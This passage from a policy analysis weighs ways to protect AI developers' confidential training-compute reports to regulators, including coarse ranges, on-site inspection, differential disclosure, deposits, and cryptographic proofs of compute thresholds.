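A government can limit what a leak would reveal by asking for less precise answers. Suppose a rival estimates that a closed model's training took 10^26 operations, but the true figure could be up to 31 times higher or lower. A leak of the exact total would remove that uncertainty. A leak of only the order of magnitude would still leave a tenfold range, and a leak showing only that the run passed 10^26 would leave a range of about thirtyfold.

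A "yes" can reveal more to a rival that has other information. If the rival knows that the developer's largest cluster could have done at most 4 × 10^26 operations, it can infer from a "yes" that the total is between 1 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26. The regulator can't prevent this, because it doesn't control what rivals learn elsewhere.

Both designs are already in use. The EU gives national authorities only the order of magnitude of training compute. Its threshold notice is close to a yes-or-no answer, although the developer must include enough information to justify it. American chemical plants that reported under the Chemical Weapons Convention also mostly gave broad ranges.

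Reporting compute as a range lets a regulator apply a threshold, as long as the threshold is at one end of the range, but it makes progress hard to follow. If a developer's largest training run grows fivefold a year, the developer could report the same tenfold range for up to about 17 months. A regulator that wanted to know whether growth was speeding up would need more precise figures.

The saving to the firm is also small. If a leaked compute total would cost the firm roughly $10 million, as assumed earlier, and the chance of a leak is 2 percent, replacing the total with an answer that reveals nothing would save an expected $200,000. A leak of training plans would cost about 20 times as much. If BIS asked only for the quarter in which a run would start, and this halved the damage from a leak, the firm's expected loss would fall by $2 million. Governments that want to collect less should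 probably start with the plans.

### Reading the records at the company

Officials could also read a developer's records at its offices without taking copies. A hacker who broke into the government's computers would then find only the officials' notes. FOIA covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, so a requester generally couldn't get the records that stayed with the developer.

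Article 78 already requires police, border and immigration authorities that develop their own high-risk AI systems to keep the technical documents on their premises. Only inspectors with the right security clearance may see the documents, but they can demand immediate access or a copy. The EU doesn't offer private companies the same arrangement. Outside evaluators such as METR have worked inside AI companies by agreement, and the SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would place government evaluators there.

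This design protects documents better than what inspectors learn from them, because an inspector could later take a job with a competitor. The company also controls the room and the files. The regulator has no copy of its own, so if a question comes up months later, the company would need to have preserved the originals and prove that it hadn't changed them.

### Giving different readers different facts

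*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes "differential disclosure," in which the type of information determines who receives it. Developers would report information about how they build and deploy models, including the compute for current and upcoming training runs, only to governments. They would report information about risks, accidents and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. Within government, a report about biological weapons might go to a biosecurity agency but not to every participating agency.

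Their principle of reciprocity would let a developer receive other firms' safety information only if it contributed its own. This would give firms something in return for reporting, which the American infrastructure program mostly failed to do, and make it harder for a competitor to read others' reports without contributing.

The proposal protects some secrets that are less valuable than the ones it shares. It would give competitors a developer's pre-release test results, and leaking those could harm the developer far more than leaking its compute total. Each developer would see its rivals' results in return, which reduces the problem, but one with an unexpectedly strong model would give away more than it received. Sharing most results only once the model is released would help, but dangers that other developers needed to know about immediately would have to be shared sooner.

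Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a new way of making a model safe may also make it more capable. They suggest removing developers' names from some reports that other firms see, but acknowledge that readers may guess who wrote them. Readers would often guess correctly because there are only a handful of leading developers.

Other parts of the proposal address motives that secrecy can't affect. Besides the loss of intellectual property, Kolt and colleagues list reputational harm and legal liability, and note that firms may lack the resources to report well. They suggest protecting firms from liability arising from taking part, which would lower the regulatory consequences of reporting. In a voluntary scheme, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. If a firm that hid a run had a 20 percent chance of losing a $10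 million deposit, hiding would cost it an extra $2 million on average. In the earlier example, the firm would then start to hide runs when the regulatory consequences reached $2.9 million instead of $900,000.

The full scheme is still a proposal, but parts of it resemble existing law. For example, starting in 2027, California must publish an annual summary of safety incidents without naming developers.

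### Proving a total without revealing it

Cryptography could let a developer prove that a run had passed a threshold, or stayed below it, without revealing the total. The usual starting point is a commitment, a number that fixes an answer without disclosing it. One common type is

C = g^x · h^r

where x is the secret number, r is a random number that hides it, and g and h are public values chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out x from C or find a different x that gives the same C. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two secret numbers. A system for training compute could work like this:

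1. Each chip counts its operations and signs a commitment to the count.
2. The developer multiplies the commitments from all the chips in the run, which gives a commitment to the total.
3. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the total is above 10^26. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why.
4. The regulator checks the signatures and the proof, but never learns any chip's count or the total.

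Steps 2 to 4 use well-established methods, but step 1 is difficult because it needs chips that count operations reliably and can't sign false counts. Nvidia's H100 can already prove its identity and which low-level software it is running, but no regulator appears to use this to measure training runs.

Researchers have also tried to prove that training happened as described. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record the weights they are working on, so inspectors could compare a sample with the developer's training records. Purely cryptographic proofs are much slower. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. The earlier example had 1.6 trillion weights, more than 100,000 times as many.

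Using these proofs for a confidential report to BIS would be expensive and would prevent only a small loss. They would be more useful for checking that a firm's report was true, which a promise of secrecy doesn't ensure. They could also help rival countries verify an agreement on training runs when neither trusts the other with its secrets. But a proof about one run doesn't show that a developer has reported all its runs, so a regulator would still need penalties and independent evidence, such as estimates of how many chips the developer has.
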